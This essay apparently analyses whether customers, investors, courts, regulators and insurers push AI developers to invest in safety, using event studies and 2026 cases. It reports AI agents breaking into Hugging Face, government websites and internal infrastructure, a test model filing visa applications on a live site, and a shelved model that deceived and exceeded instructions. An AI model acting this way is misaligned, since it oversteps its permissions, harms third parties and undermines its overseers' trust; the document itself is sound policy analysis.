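*Are companies better off with AI?* (Song, Deng and Wang, 2024), the largest event study devoted to AI failures, covers 120 failures at listed companies. It found that the failures reduced the companies' value, with larger percentage losses at small companies and in more recent years. The difference by size would be expected, since a failure that costs $100 million takes 10% of the value of a $1 billion company but 0.01% of the value of a $1 trillion company.

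Song and colleagues also found that inaccurate results hurt share prices most, followed by safety failures, privacy failures and unfair treatment. Similarly, the accounting firms' clients were much less forgiving of a failed audit than of a hacked email system. An investor who agrees with this ranking would worry more about an agent that does its job badly than about one that leaks data. However, the study appeared in 2024, so it doesn't cover the 2026 incidents with autonomous agents.

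*How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (Durongkadej, Hu and Wang, 2024) reported that American banks and other financial companies lost an average of 21.04 percent of their market value in the short term after AI incidents. For a bank worth $50 billion, that would be about $10.5 billion.

The study covers only five companies, too few to support such a figure. If one company lost 80 percent of its value for some other reason and the other four lost about 6 percent each, the average loss would still be about 21 percent. In the study, companies with AI incidents also had a higher risk of bankruptcy and weaker cash flows than companies without them, so some of the five may already have been in trouble when the news about their AI came out.

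Another reason for doubt is that financial companies as a group lost only 0.13 percent over three days. If investors had concluded that a faulty AI system could destroy a fifth of a bank's value, they should have been more worried about other banks with similar systems.

*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) reports a finding by Jiang and colleagues (2026) that share prices react less to AI incidents when the company had already disclosed the risk. The obvious explanation is that investors had already priced in the risk. But large companies may also disclose more kinds of AI risk, and Song and colleagues found that large companies lose less anyway. If so, disclosure could simply reflect a company's size and not itself protect the share price.

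### Whether investors charge for AI risk in advance

Investors may also mark down a company before anything goes wrong. In Ceccarelli and Wang (2026), in *The Social Risks of Generative AI*, the value of a company is, in simplified form,

value = (normal cash flow − p × loss) / (r + λ)

Here p is the yearly chance of a serious AI failure, r is the return investors would require without this risk, and λ is the extra return they demand for bearing it. If r is 5 percent, a company that earns $2.5 billion a year is worth $50 billion. If p is 2 percent and a failure would cost $1 billion, expected yearly cash flow falls by $20 million and the company's value by $0.4 billion. If λ is 0.1 percentage points, the value falls by nearly another $1 billion. The extra return investors demand can therefore cost shareholders more than the expected loss does.

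Ceccarelli and Wang tested the idea on the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, which made the risks of AI more obvious to investors. Over the following two weeks, shares in companies with poor environmental, social and governance ratings returned 4 percentage points less than shares in companies with good ratings, after the researchers adjusted for how much each company stood to gain from AI. The scores for data privacy and security had the strongest link to returns. Analysts didn't change their earnings forecasts to match, and options that protect against a crash became relatively more expensive for the poorly rated companies. Both results fit a rise in λ better than a fall in expected cash flow.

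The study left out technology companies, so its results are about the buyers of AI and not its vendors. They suggest that a buyer's own shareholders may reward it for handling AI carefully, which would be another reason to restrict an agent. But the ratings predate ChatGPT and measure a company's general conduct, so they can't show whether investors would notice that a particular company had tightened its agents' permissions.

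In *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, Shen (2026) sorted 7,787 *Wall Street Journal* articles about AI risk from 2016 to 2025 by type of risk, estimated how strongly each company's shares moved with each type of news, and checked whether the more sensitive shares earned higher returns. They did so only for misinformation news, where the most sensitive shares earned about half a percentage point a month more than the least sensitive, after adjusting for other known influences. Sensitivity to privacy and security news had no reliable effect on returns.

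Even the misinformation result seems to be mostly about regulation, since the peaks in that category came from events such as the passage of the EU AI Act and American executive orders on AI. Shen couldn't test failures of AI systems themselves, the category closest to an agent that breaks out of a test, because they didn't produce enough distinct coverage.

Even given these findings, a vendor's shares should still fall by the expected cost of an incident. Investors demand extra return for risks that they can't avoid by owning many different shares. If a break-in at one vendor sends customers to a rival, someone who owns shares in both loses little overall. A failure that made customers distrust every AI product would be harder to diversify away, so such incidents are the most likely to raise the industry's cost of capital. Shen's data end in December 2025 and can't show whether the events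 of 2026 had this effect.

### What Anthropic told investors, and OpenAI's missing share price

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was publicly traded, so researchers can't run an event study on either company for that summer. Several other developers were listed, including Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and SpaceX, which owns SpaceXAI and went public in June. But AI is only one part of what these companies sell, so their share prices also reflect their other businesses.

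Anthropic went public on November 19. It raised a record $81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026) and started trading at a value of $1.5 trillion (Scripps News, *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO*, 2026). At that value, an abnormal return of −1 percent would cost shareholders $15 billion. Anthropic's next serious security incident will be the first chance to see how investors react to one at a large company that depends almost entirely on AI models.

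*Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that the risk section of Anthropic's prospectus runs to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) describes a warning that models could take harmful actions at scale without human intervention. Anthropic also told investors that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, and that misaligned models used inside the company could introduce weaknesses into its systems or into the training of later models.

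The prospectus also describes how bad publicity could drive away Anthropic's customers. In February 2026, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products after the company refused to let the military use its models for all lawful purposes. The Defense Department then labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but an appeals panel upheld the label in September, and Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. Anthropic says in the filing that the dispute could lead customers to delay purchases, buy elsewhere or demand extra protection in their contracts, much as a security incident can.

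Companies have a legal reason to mention every risk they can think of, because shareholders may sue over one they left out. The length of the warnings is therefore a poor measure of the danger. Investors bought the shares less than a month after the prospectus became public, but nobody knows how much more they would have paid for a company without these risks.

OpenAI's fundraising offers a rough substitute for a share price. In September it hoped to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. By December 1 it was seeking no more than $20 billion at $1.25 trillion, because investors showed less interest than it expected, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). The target valuation fell by $150 billion, or about 11 percent.

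The summer's incidents may account for only part of the reduction. The headline *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount* (Estrada, 2026) links the delay in listing to safety, and Sam Altman told *Fortune* that the company wouldn't rush to go public. But OpenAI set its September target two months after the break-in, when it had already seen some of the reaction. Competition from Anthropic and doubts about AI valuations in general could also have put investors off. The target was only what OpenAI hoped to get, and may have been too high from the start.

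### Which incidents reach investors

Investors can react only to incidents they hear about. In the United States, companies that file with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must disclose material risks, meaning those that a reasonable investor would probably consider important. Allmendinger and colleagues tested how well this requirement works for AI. They collected 9,001 incidents and 18,229 filings by 328 companies, and used language models to sort both into 24 types of risk. For 1,901 of the incidents, at least one company involved had filed both before and after it happened.

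Half of the 1,901 incidents involved a type of risk that the company hadn't disclosed beforehand and didn't disclose in its next filing. Disclosure depended heavily on who suffered the harm. Filings covered the relevant risk for 67 percent of system failures, such as errors and security weaknesses, but for only 2 percent of harms to society, such as disinformation and damage to the news media.

In November 2024, Alphabet's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, and changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60 to 80 percent. Alphabet's filings before and after these incidents included the first type of risk but not the second.

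Companies that list more types of risk will match more incidents by luck, so the researchers estimated the rate expected by chance by shuffling the risk types among each company's incidents within each year. Companies had disclosed the relevant risk in advance for 1 percent of the harms to society, compared with the 29 percent expected by chance.

Disclosure has improved quickly for the incidents that matter most to buyers. The share of all incidents with no matching disclosure fell from 68 percent in 2022 to 26 percent in the first half of 2026, and among system failures it was 19 percent in 2024–26. The share hardly changed for harms to society. Companies seem to have added AI warnings at about the same time, after the release of ChatGPT, rather than in response to their own failures. Companies that had not disclosed the relevant risk before an incident added it afterward in only 9 percent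 of cases.

Most of these warnings are also very general. Only 1 percent of the 1,901 incidents led a company to revise its risk section to mention the product, technology or harm involved, and companies reported fewer than 2 percent of the incidents themselves. Meta, for example, added AI agents to its list of risks without acknowledging that such an incident had already happened. Investors who read only the filings would therefore seldom learn that an AI agent had done damage.

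Chincholikar and Chawla (2026), in *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, found a similar result with a different method. They searched company filings from the year after each of 307 incidents at 21 companies. The filings specifically mentioned only four of the incidents, and referred to three more only through a related legal consequence. These seven cases tended to involve measurable losses or formal legal action. Zillow reported an impact of about $304 million, and General Motors reported about $478 million at its driverless-car company, Cruise. The severity of the harm made no detectable difference to whether an incident was disclosed, although seven cases are too few to settle that.

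Both studies suggest that a harm affects investors mainly when somebody can make the company pay for it. A customer whose privacy is violated can sue, but nobody in particular can sue when news becomes slightly less reliable. Even when filings covered system safety failures, the relevant passages for 245 of 383 incidents mentioned only harm to the company, such as possible fines, lost revenue or a damaged reputation.

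The data cover what companies disclosed, not what the incidents cost. An undisclosed incident may have cost the company nothing, or the company may not have reported the cost. For a company as large as Alphabet, an incident could also have cost millions of dollars and still been too small to matter to investors. Amazon had disclosed the relevant type of risk for only 8 of 150 incidents in which its systems injured workers or failed users, and Apple for 12 of 72.

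The study also leaves out companies that don't file with the SEC, such as OpenAI, which was linked to more incidents than any company in the sample except Alphabet. In *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025) blame the gap on a 2012 law that made it easier for large companies to raise money without going public. They want Congress to reverse the law and the SEC to require prompt reports of important AI incidents.

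The SEC requires listed companies to report a material cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. That rule could require Anthropic to report a theft of its customer records, but there is no equivalent AI rule on what it would have to report, or when, if one of its agents broke into somebody else's computers. The general rules against misleading investors would still apply.

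### Lawsuits by shareholders, customers and states

A fall in the share price can lead shareholders to sue, arguing that the company hid a risk and so they overpaid for their shares. Lawyers use event studies to estimate the damages. Suppose the $50 billion vendor had described escaped agents as only a possibility after its agents had already escaped. If a third of its shares changed hands at the inflated price, and the abnormal return of −1.8 percent measures the inflation, the buyers lost about $0.3 billion. Choosing a different benchmark could change that figure by hundreds of millions of dollars, so Brattle's warning about spillovers matters in court.

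Regulators have punished this kind of omission before. Facebook paid $100 million in 2019 to settle SEC charges that it had misled investors about the misuse of user data, and the former Yahoo paid $35 million in 2018 for failing to disclose a huge breach. Both sums were small for companies of that size.

Lawsuits over statements about AI are still fairly rare. Strauss and colleagues counted seven American securities class actions in 2023, 14 in 2024 and 12 in 2025 as of October. They call the rise nearly exponential, but three small counts are weak evidence for that. Some suits of this kind concern companies that exaggerated what their AI could do, so the total would overstate the legal cost of security incidents. Bloomberg Government's *SEC’s 700% Increase in AI Disclosures Sets Stage for Litigation* also describes litigation over AI disclosures as limited so far, but predicts more because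 so many companies now write about AI in their filings.

Customers can sue too, but their contracts often cap what they can recover. Third parties haven't agreed to any cap, so their claims could cost the vendor more, although each victim has to prove that the vendor was legally responsible and may not be able to afford to sue.

The *Los Angeles Times* reported that California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. A state government has the money to litigate, and the case is important because it can proceed even if no customers leave OpenAI.

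Later incidents may be more expensive for every developer because courts could find them foreseeable. In July 2026, a company could perhaps argue that it hadn't expected hundreds of agents to cooperate in a break-in during a test. After months of news coverage and published investigations, that argument would be much weaker. Developers also have a reason to say less about their own near misses, because a published warning could become evidence that they knew about the danger.

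The court hasn't decided the case, so any estimate of its cost is a guess. If investors saw a one-in-five chance that OpenAI would have to pay $2 billion, the expected cost would be $0.4 billion. That is about 0.03 percent of the value OpenAI is seeking, too little to notice in its fundraising. A court order to change how OpenAI tests its models could matter more than the money, because it might delay new products.

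Past cases suggest that legal pressure can change how a company acts. Meta shut down Facebook's face recognition system in November 2021, eight months after a court approved a $650 million settlement with users in Illinois. Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its vehicles after an accident in October 2023. Allmendinger and colleagues attribute such changes to pressure from courts, regulators and the press, not to anything the companies had told investors.

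### Fines under the EU AI Act

Fines can be much larger than the damages in most lawsuits, relative to a vendor's income. The EU AI Act allows penalties of up to €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a developer with €20 billion in turnover, the maximum would be €1.4 billion.

That ceiling applies only to practices the law bans outright, such as using AI to manipulate people in harmful ways. A developer whose agents escaped from a test would more likely face the lower ceiling for makers of general-purpose models, €15 million or 3 percent of turnover. For the same developer, that would be €600 million. Regulators would also have to show that the company broke one of its duties under the act, since an incident alone isn't an offense.

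The maximum fine is a poor guide to what a vendor should expect to pay. If a serious incident had a one-in-ten chance of leading to a fine, and a typical fine was a fifth of the €600 million maximum, the expected penalty would be €12 million per incident. Regulators can raise that figure by acting more often, without a change in the law. Developers will therefore probably learn more about their likely penalties from the first few decisions than from the text of the act.

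The act also requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to the authorities, but they don't have to tell the public. A company choosing between two vendors may therefore not know that a regulator has a report about one of them. Unless the regulator announces a penalty, the incident can cost the vendor money without affecting its sales.

### Insurance for vendors and buyers

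An insurer normally sets a premium by estimating the expected loss and adding a margin for expenses and profit. For AI, the loss is difficult to estimate because insurers, like buyers, have few comparable events. The bigger difficulty is that many customers depend on the same few models.

Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, and each has a 2 percent chance a year of losing $20 million because an AI agent fails. The insurer should expect 20 claims a year, or $400 million. If the failures are independent, it will very rarely have more than 35 claims, or $700 million. But if all 1,000 companies use the same model and a single flaw would affect them all, the insurer faces a 2 percent chance of owing $20 billion at once. The expected loss is still $400 million, but most insurers couldn't survive a year with $20 billion in claims.

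According to Nolan, Anthropic's prospectus warns that any single insurer, and perhaps even the whole industry, may be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Developers already had trouble buying large policies in 2025. In October of that year, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, though one person familiar with the policy said the amount was much lower. Even $300 million would have covered only 6 percent of a $5 billion claim. The largest developers therefore bear most of their own risk, which gives them more reason to prevent a disaster than a fully insured company would have.

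Some insurers responded by moving to exclude AI from ordinary business policies. In November 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to offer policies that exclude AI liabilities, although AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusion at that point. Verisk, which writes standard wording for many American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. These exclusions let an insurer cover a company's other risks without having to estimate the risk from its AI.

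Other insurers began to sell cover for AI failures. In 2025 Armilla, a startup working with insurers at Lloyd's of London, introduced a policy for losses from AI tools that perform worse than expected. Armilla tests a model before covering it and can refuse one that seems too unreliable. The buyer gets an outside assessment of the product as well as financial protection, but testing a chatbot's accuracy reveals little about whether an agent will stay within its permissions.

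An insurance exclusion makes AI riskier for a buyer even when the AI itself hasn't changed. The company in the earlier example, whose agent saves it $2 million a year but might cause a $20 million loss, may have assumed that its existing policy would cover that loss. With an exclusion, the company would bear all of it. If the company is too small to absorb the loss, it might have to buy separate cover or give up the agent, even though nothing has gone wrong.

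Insurance conditions are more likely to change how buyers use AI than which vendor they choose. With a 6 percent chance of the loss and a margin of 30 percent, the company's premium would be about $1.56 million a year. If human approval of risky actions reduced the chance to 2 percent, the premium could fall to $0.52 million. The control costs $0.2 million and would save the company more than $1 million in premiums. But the insurer has to check that the control exists. If it charges every customer the same premium, an insured company has less reason to pay for the control than an uninsured one.

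An insurer could put pressure on AI vendors by charging more to customers of riskier vendors. It would first need enough claims to compare them. If serious losses remain rare, that will take years, and the vendors may have replaced their models by then. For now, an insurer can more easily ask whether a company limits its AI agents' access than judge whether OpenAI or Anthropic is the safer supplier.

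There is little public evidence yet on how many buyers have restricted or abandoned AI because of their insurance. Most business policies last a year, so many companies that renewed just before the Hugging Face break-in won't negotiate new terms until the middle of 2027.

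## Whether customer reactions give AI developers a reason to invest in safety

Lost customers, lawsuits and fines make an AI security incident more expensive for the vendor, but prevention costs money too. A vendor that cares only about profit will pay for a safety measure when

cost of the measure < Δp × (lost profit + penalties)

Here Δp is how much the measure reduces the chance of an incident. Lost profit comes from customers who leave, buy less or never sign up. Penalties include fines, damages and settlements.

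Suppose a developer makes $10 billion in profit a year, and a serious incident would cost it 2 percent of that, or $200 million, plus $100 million in penalties. A measure that lowers the chance of an incident this year from 30 to 10 percent would be worth 20 percent of $300 million, or $60 million, to the developer.

If the incident would also do $2 billion of harm to third parties, the measure would prevent $400 million of expected harm to them. The developer will still turn it down at a price of $100 million. The measure would be worth buying for the developer only if customers' reactions to the incident reduced its profit by at least 4 percent, twice as much as in the example.

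A loss of 2 percent is a reasonable guess. SolarWinds lost a few extra customers in every hundred after its breach, and OpenAI's apparent shortfall against Anthropic between July and October 2026 was about 1 percent of the firms paying it. The measure's value to the developer depends just as much on how long customers stay away, rising from $30 million if they return after three months to $220 million if they stay away for five years.

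### Reputation as a reason to be careful

Economists have long argued that the prospect of future sales can keep a seller honest. Benjamin Klein and Keith Leffler, in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (1981), asked why a seller would keep a promise about quality that no court enforces. A seller that cheats saves money at once but loses later sales, so honesty pays if those sales are profitable enough. In a simplified version that allows for customers who don't notice or don't leave, a vendor stays careful if

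s < q × f × π / r

The vendor saves s each year by skimping on safety. Skimping adds q to the yearly chance that customers catch the vendor. If they do, they permanently reduce its yearly profit, π, by a fraction f. The interest rate is r.

Suppose skimping on safety saves a developer $100 million a year and the interest rate is 10 percent. If customers were certain to notice and all left for good, a yearly profit of just over $10 million would be enough to keep the developer careful. If the chance that they notice is 20 percent and the customers who leave account for only 2 percent of profit, the developer needs to earn more than $2.5 billion a year. The developer in the example earns $10 billion, so it would stay careful. But if the customers came back after a year, its expected loss from skimping would fall from $400 million to $40 million, and skimping would be profitable.

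Carl Shapiro, in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations* (1983), added that a good reputation is an investment. A new seller has to offer good products at the price of poor ones until buyers recognize their quality, and it recovers the cost later by charging more. The longer buyers take to learn, the larger that premium has to be.

Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, applied similar reasoning to AI in December 2025. WIRED's *Anthropic’s Daniela Amodei Believes the Market Will Reward Safe AI* reports that she compared disclosing a model's weaknesses to publishing a car's crash tests. Footage of a dummy hitting the windshield is alarming, but it can win customers for a manufacturer that then fixes the car. The same month, Kahn's *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’* (2025) reported that the company's focus on safety was helping it win large business customers.

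Large customers could have disproportionate influence because they supply most of the developers' business revenue and are the most likely to have security teams that can judge a vendor. When one of them demands a protection, developers also tend to give it to every customer, as with the bank's encrypted logs.

Anthropic's success is still weak evidence that customers will pay for safety. They may have chosen Claude because it did their work better, and when a product is both safer and more capable, buying it doesn't show which quality the customer wanted. Fortune's *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI* (2026) reports that Amodei's brother Dario, Anthropic's chief executive, has also acknowledged that it is difficult to balance safety with commercial pressure.

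### Hidden quality and the race to release

Reputation gives vendors a reason to invest in safety only if customers can eventually tell a careful vendor from a careless one. *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) explained how good products can disappear from a market when buyers can't recognize them. Suppose a year of service from a careful AI vendor is worth $100 per employee to a buyer, and a year from a careless one is worth $60. If half the vendors are careful and buyers can't tell which, they will pay no more than $80. A careful vendor with costs of $90 per employee loses money, so it cuts its spending on safety or leaves the market. Once buyers realize this, they will pay only $60.

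Ross Anderson, a computer security researcher, argued in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001) that software buyers had little reason to pay extra for protection they couldn't measure. He also argued that in markets where an early lead tends to last, it was rational for a vendor to release a product quickly and fix its security later.

Buyers can rely on a vendor's record instead of inspecting the product when failures happen often. A model that invents facts will damage its vendor's reputation within days, and customers can test for that themselves. But a weak barrier around a test environment may cause no trouble for years, and until it does, a careless vendor's record will look as good as any other.

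Customers also reward developers for releasing models quickly. Suppose the safety measure worth $60 million would delay a new model by two months, and rivals would take 3 percent of the developer's yearly profit in the meantime. The delay would cost the developer $300 million, five times the measure's value. Even if customers would leave after an incident, their demand for new models may therefore be the developer's strongest reason not to prevent one.

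More than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies signed a petition in July 2026 urging Washington to support an international system for slowing AI development. They said that no developer could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A year earlier, OpenAI had allowed for such pressure in its safety rules, writing that "we may adjust our requirements" if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, according to Fortune (2025).

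Some skepticism is reasonable about the belief that no company can slow down alone, since every company that doesn't try can use it as an excuse. Industry-wide rules may also be harder on small competitors than on the companies asking for them. According to WIRED, David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". OpenAI slowed some of its work on its own in August 2026, so competition doesn't make a slowdown impossible, but it may limit how long one lasts. OpenAI began releasing its Astra model to businesses on September 3, less than four weeks after announcing that it would slow the model's development. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) describes OpenAI as trying to regain the initiative.

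A company that checks an agent's actions itself gains less from switching to a more careful vendor, which further weakens the pressure on vendors to invest in safety. But these checks can also reduce vendors' revenue, because an agent that waits for human approval does less work and uses fewer tokens. If the companies in VentureBeat's August survey did become less willing to let agents act alone, every vendor of agents lost some potential sales.

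That loss gives the developer responsible for an incident too little reason to prevent the next one. Suppose an incident at one developer costs it and two rivals $200 million each in profit because buyers become wary of all agents. Preventing the incident would save the industry $600 million, but the developer would count only its own $200 million when deciding whether to pay for the safety measure.

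### Who bears each kind of risk

Customers put the most pressure on a vendor over losses that they would suffer themselves.

| Risk | Who bears most of the loss | Likely customer pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of customer data | Customers and the people described in their files | Moderate, and stronger on new sales than on renewals |
| Service failure or damage to customers' systems | Customers | Strong, especially if the vendor failed at its main job |
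| Harm to outsiders | Third parties | Weak |
| Catastrophe | The public, including customers | Very weak before the event, and too late afterward |

Firms that lost money because of NotPetya often stopped using the suppliers responsible, while Deloitte's existing clients mostly stayed after its email breach. The Hugging Face break-in harmed outsiders and had little visible effect on sales, which fits the pattern in the table.

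When an AI product harms outsiders, customers may still treat the incident as a warning about the product. A company that reads about agents breaking into Hugging Face can reasonably wonder what the same vendor's agents might do on its own network. This gives the vendor some reason to protect outsiders, but only to the extent that customers think they face the same danger. The vendor loses most of that reason if it can persuade customers that the failure happened in a test with unusual settings.

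The market fails most badly at preventing catastrophes. Suppose a model has a one-in-1,000 chance of doing $10 trillion of damage, an expected harm of $10 billion. If the developer is worth $1.5 trillion, as Anthropic was when it began trading, its shareholders can't lose more than that, so their expected loss is at most $1.5 billion. They therefore have a financial reason to spend at most 15 percent of what prevention is worth. Reputation can't make up the difference, because customers learn from failures, which is too late when the failure is a catastrophe.

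Customer pressure over small incidents could still reduce the chance of a large one if the same measures prevent both. Better isolation of a test environment stops an agent from cheating on an evaluation and might also stop a much more dangerous model from escaping. Measures that customers adopt for themselves don't have this benefit. A bank's approval rules protect its own systems but don't affect a model that OpenAI is still training.

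### Whether punishing disclosure encourages concealment

If customers leave a vendor for admitting to an incident, they also give it a reason to hide the next one. Suppose the developer in the example discovers an incident that nobody outside the company knows about. Disclosing it would cost $300 million. Hiding it would cost $600 million if someone found out, and nothing otherwise. If the developer considers only money, it does better to hide the incident whenever the chance of discovery is below one half.

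Customers are likely to learn of an incident when an agent breaks into another company, because the victim may notice and say so. Hugging Face announced that it had been broken into five days before OpenAI revealed its agents' role. Customers are much less likely to find out when a model misbehaves inside the developer's systems and staff stop it in time. These near misses are the easiest incidents to hide, but they are often the best opportunity to learn how a safeguard failed.

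Existing reporting rules don't ensure that the public learns about AI incidents. In *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, the research organization GovAI observes that although several jurisdictions already require reports, the public learned about recent incidents through independent research and disclosures by AI companies, victims and government evaluators. California officials said that even the Hugging Face incident fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting.

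Developers have nonetheless disclosed a good deal. In October, Anthropic revealed that a model it was testing had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website after a practice version of the form failed to load. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that Anthropic itself told the government about the episode and that no applications were processed. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave it a legal reason to reveal such problems before investors could accuse it of hiding them.

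Customers have given developers little reason to regret being open, since OpenAI's share of firms rose during the months of its disclosures. California's lawsuit probably gives developers more reason to fear publicity. A buyer could still accidentally penalize openness by comparing vendors on the number of incidents they publish. If one vendor publishes 19 of its 20 incidents and another publishes two of its 40, the second looks far safer by that count. Buyers would do better to ask how each vendor searches for incidents, and to reserve their harshest response for failures that the vendor knew about and hid.

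### What moved OpenAI

After July 2026, OpenAI slowed model development, shelved a finished model and published cases of its agents misbehaving. These actions help test how much customers matter, because all three could have lost it business. OpenAI must have either had reason to expect a larger benefit or cared about something besides profit.

The slowdown had begun by the end of July. According to Axios, Sam Altman called the Hugging Face break-in the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it had forced OpenAI to pause training. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, described a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) on the company's latest models intended for release. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer.

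OpenAI also isolated risky work from the internet more strictly and expanded its monitoring. Staff are supposed to pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is false. OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing cost of the work it covers. For a developer that spends $1 billion a year on computing for such work, monitoring would add $200 million, more than three times what the safety measure in the example was worth.

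The company attributed these steps to the break-in and to evidence that its upcoming Astra model might have "Critical" cyber capabilities, the highest level in its safety rules. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards during the development of such a model, even if the company never plans to release it. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) also attributes the slower work on Astra to that requirement. OpenAI said Astra had no part in the Hugging Face attack, so the company might have slowed work on it even without the break-in.

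None of these reasons involves customers, and work on products for them continued during the slowdown, as Fortune (2026) reported. OpenAI also said it would not pass the cost of monitoring directly to customers, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). In Shapiro's model, buyers pay a premium for quality they trust. OpenAI's decision suggests that it doubted customers would pay a premium for monitoring, although it could hope to recover the money by keeping or attracting more customers.

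Political pressure is a more plausible influence, but the timing doesn't fully fit. According to TechSpot, Senator Bernie Sanders warned AI companies little more than a week before the August announcement that the Senate might act against any that didn't slow down. Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that OpenAI didn't answer questions about when its slowdown began. But Altman was already describing a pause in July, so Sanders's warning can't have caused that pause. Altman had also discussed slowing AI development with White House officials by then, and may have expected the government to act if OpenAI didn't.

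OpenAI also had its own systems to protect. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, it acknowledged that its agents had compromised parts of its internal research infrastructure. That risk gives a company a strong reason to contain its models, whatever customers think. The vendor's calculation should therefore include direct damage to the vendor along with lost profit and penalties.

The case for customer influence is stronger for OpenAI's decision in September to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). Customers would dislike both traits in an agent they were paying for. A manager who asks an agent for a report doesn't want it to change the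 database as well and then misdescribe what it did. In cases like this, a safety failure is also a product defect, so OpenAI would have had a commercial reason to hold the model back even without a regulator.

Staff and politics also influenced OpenAI's decision to shelve the model. According to *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026), the company's researchers had raised the concerns, and it confirmed the decision the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump. OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models the previous week, after disclosing that agents had entered government websites without permission. Shelving the model probably cost OpenAI less than it would have a month earlier, because the company already had a new Astra model on sale.

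OpenAI's publication of 19 cases by mid-October is the hardest step to explain. The company had notified EU authorities about the Hugging Face incident, but that didn't oblige it to describe other cases to the public. Some victims already knew what had happened, and outside investigators were asking questions, so OpenAI may have preferred to publish its own account first. Customers' boards had also begun asking vendors to prove they could contain their agents, but there is no public evidence that these requests led to the disclosures.

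Regulators' influence is easiest to see in OpenAI's published documents. In May, two months before the break-in, OpenAI (2026) published a governance framework explaining how its practices matched California's AI safety law and the EU's code for general-purpose models. Much of the framework applied rules the company already had, so it is stronger evidence that OpenAI wanted to demonstrate compliance than that it changed its conduct.

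The public evidence suggests that the changes came mainly from the break-in itself, OpenAI's earlier rules and its staff's judgment, with some pressure from governments. Customers may have mattered more than this evidence shows, because a large bank, for example, could have privately threatened to cancel a contract, and OpenAI would have had little reason to mention it. If California's lawsuit reveals internal messages about lost sales or contract renewals, those messages would be much better evidence than the company's blog posts.

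### Ways to strengthen the pressure

OpenAI has asked governments for "interventions that shift incentives" so that safety keeps pace with AI capabilities. This suggests that OpenAI doesn't think its customers already provide enough of an incentive. It also wants governments to require companies that use AI to secure their own systems, which would leave customers with part of the work.

Four remedies would change different parts of the developer's calculation. The table uses the same safety measure as before, which cuts the chance of an incident by 20 percentage points. It starts with a market in which half of all incidents stay hidden and cost the developer nothing. The last three rows assume that public reporting is already in place.

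| Situation | What changes | Value of the measure to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Half of incidents stay hidden | Customers and courts can respond only to the rest | $30 million |
| Mandatory public reporting | Every incident becomes known | $60 million |
| Independent audits | Customers move 1% of yearly profit to developers that pass | $160 million |
| Full liability | The developer pays for all $2 billion of third-party harm | $440 million |
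| Shared buyer standards | Customers worth 2% of yearly profit refuse to buy without the measure | $260 million |

The figures depend on the assumptions, but they show why incident reporting alone can't give developers enough reason to invest in safety. Reporting lets customers and courts react, but in this example the measure is worth only $40 million to the developer even when customers react fully, and penalties add another $20 million. Reporting is still useful because the other remedies depend on knowing what happened.

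Much of the current effort goes into reports to governments. After Anthropic's visa disclosure, a White House task force said developers must immediately disclose incidents, and it put a Pentagon official in charge of designing the process, according to Hoefer. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) goes further and recommends coordinating with affected parties, notifying the government and sharing information publicly, but these practices are voluntary. Customers can't respond to a confidential report, though it may help officials.

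GovAI wants mandatory reporting to include near misses and incidents during training, testing and internal use. It also proposes trying out safe harbors, which protect companies that report early and candidly. A broad safe harbor could weaken lawsuits by people the incident harmed, but a narrower one could stop regulators from punishing a company for the report while leaving victims free to sue. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) argues that the way California carries out its law will affect AI governance elsewhere, so the state's choices matter here.

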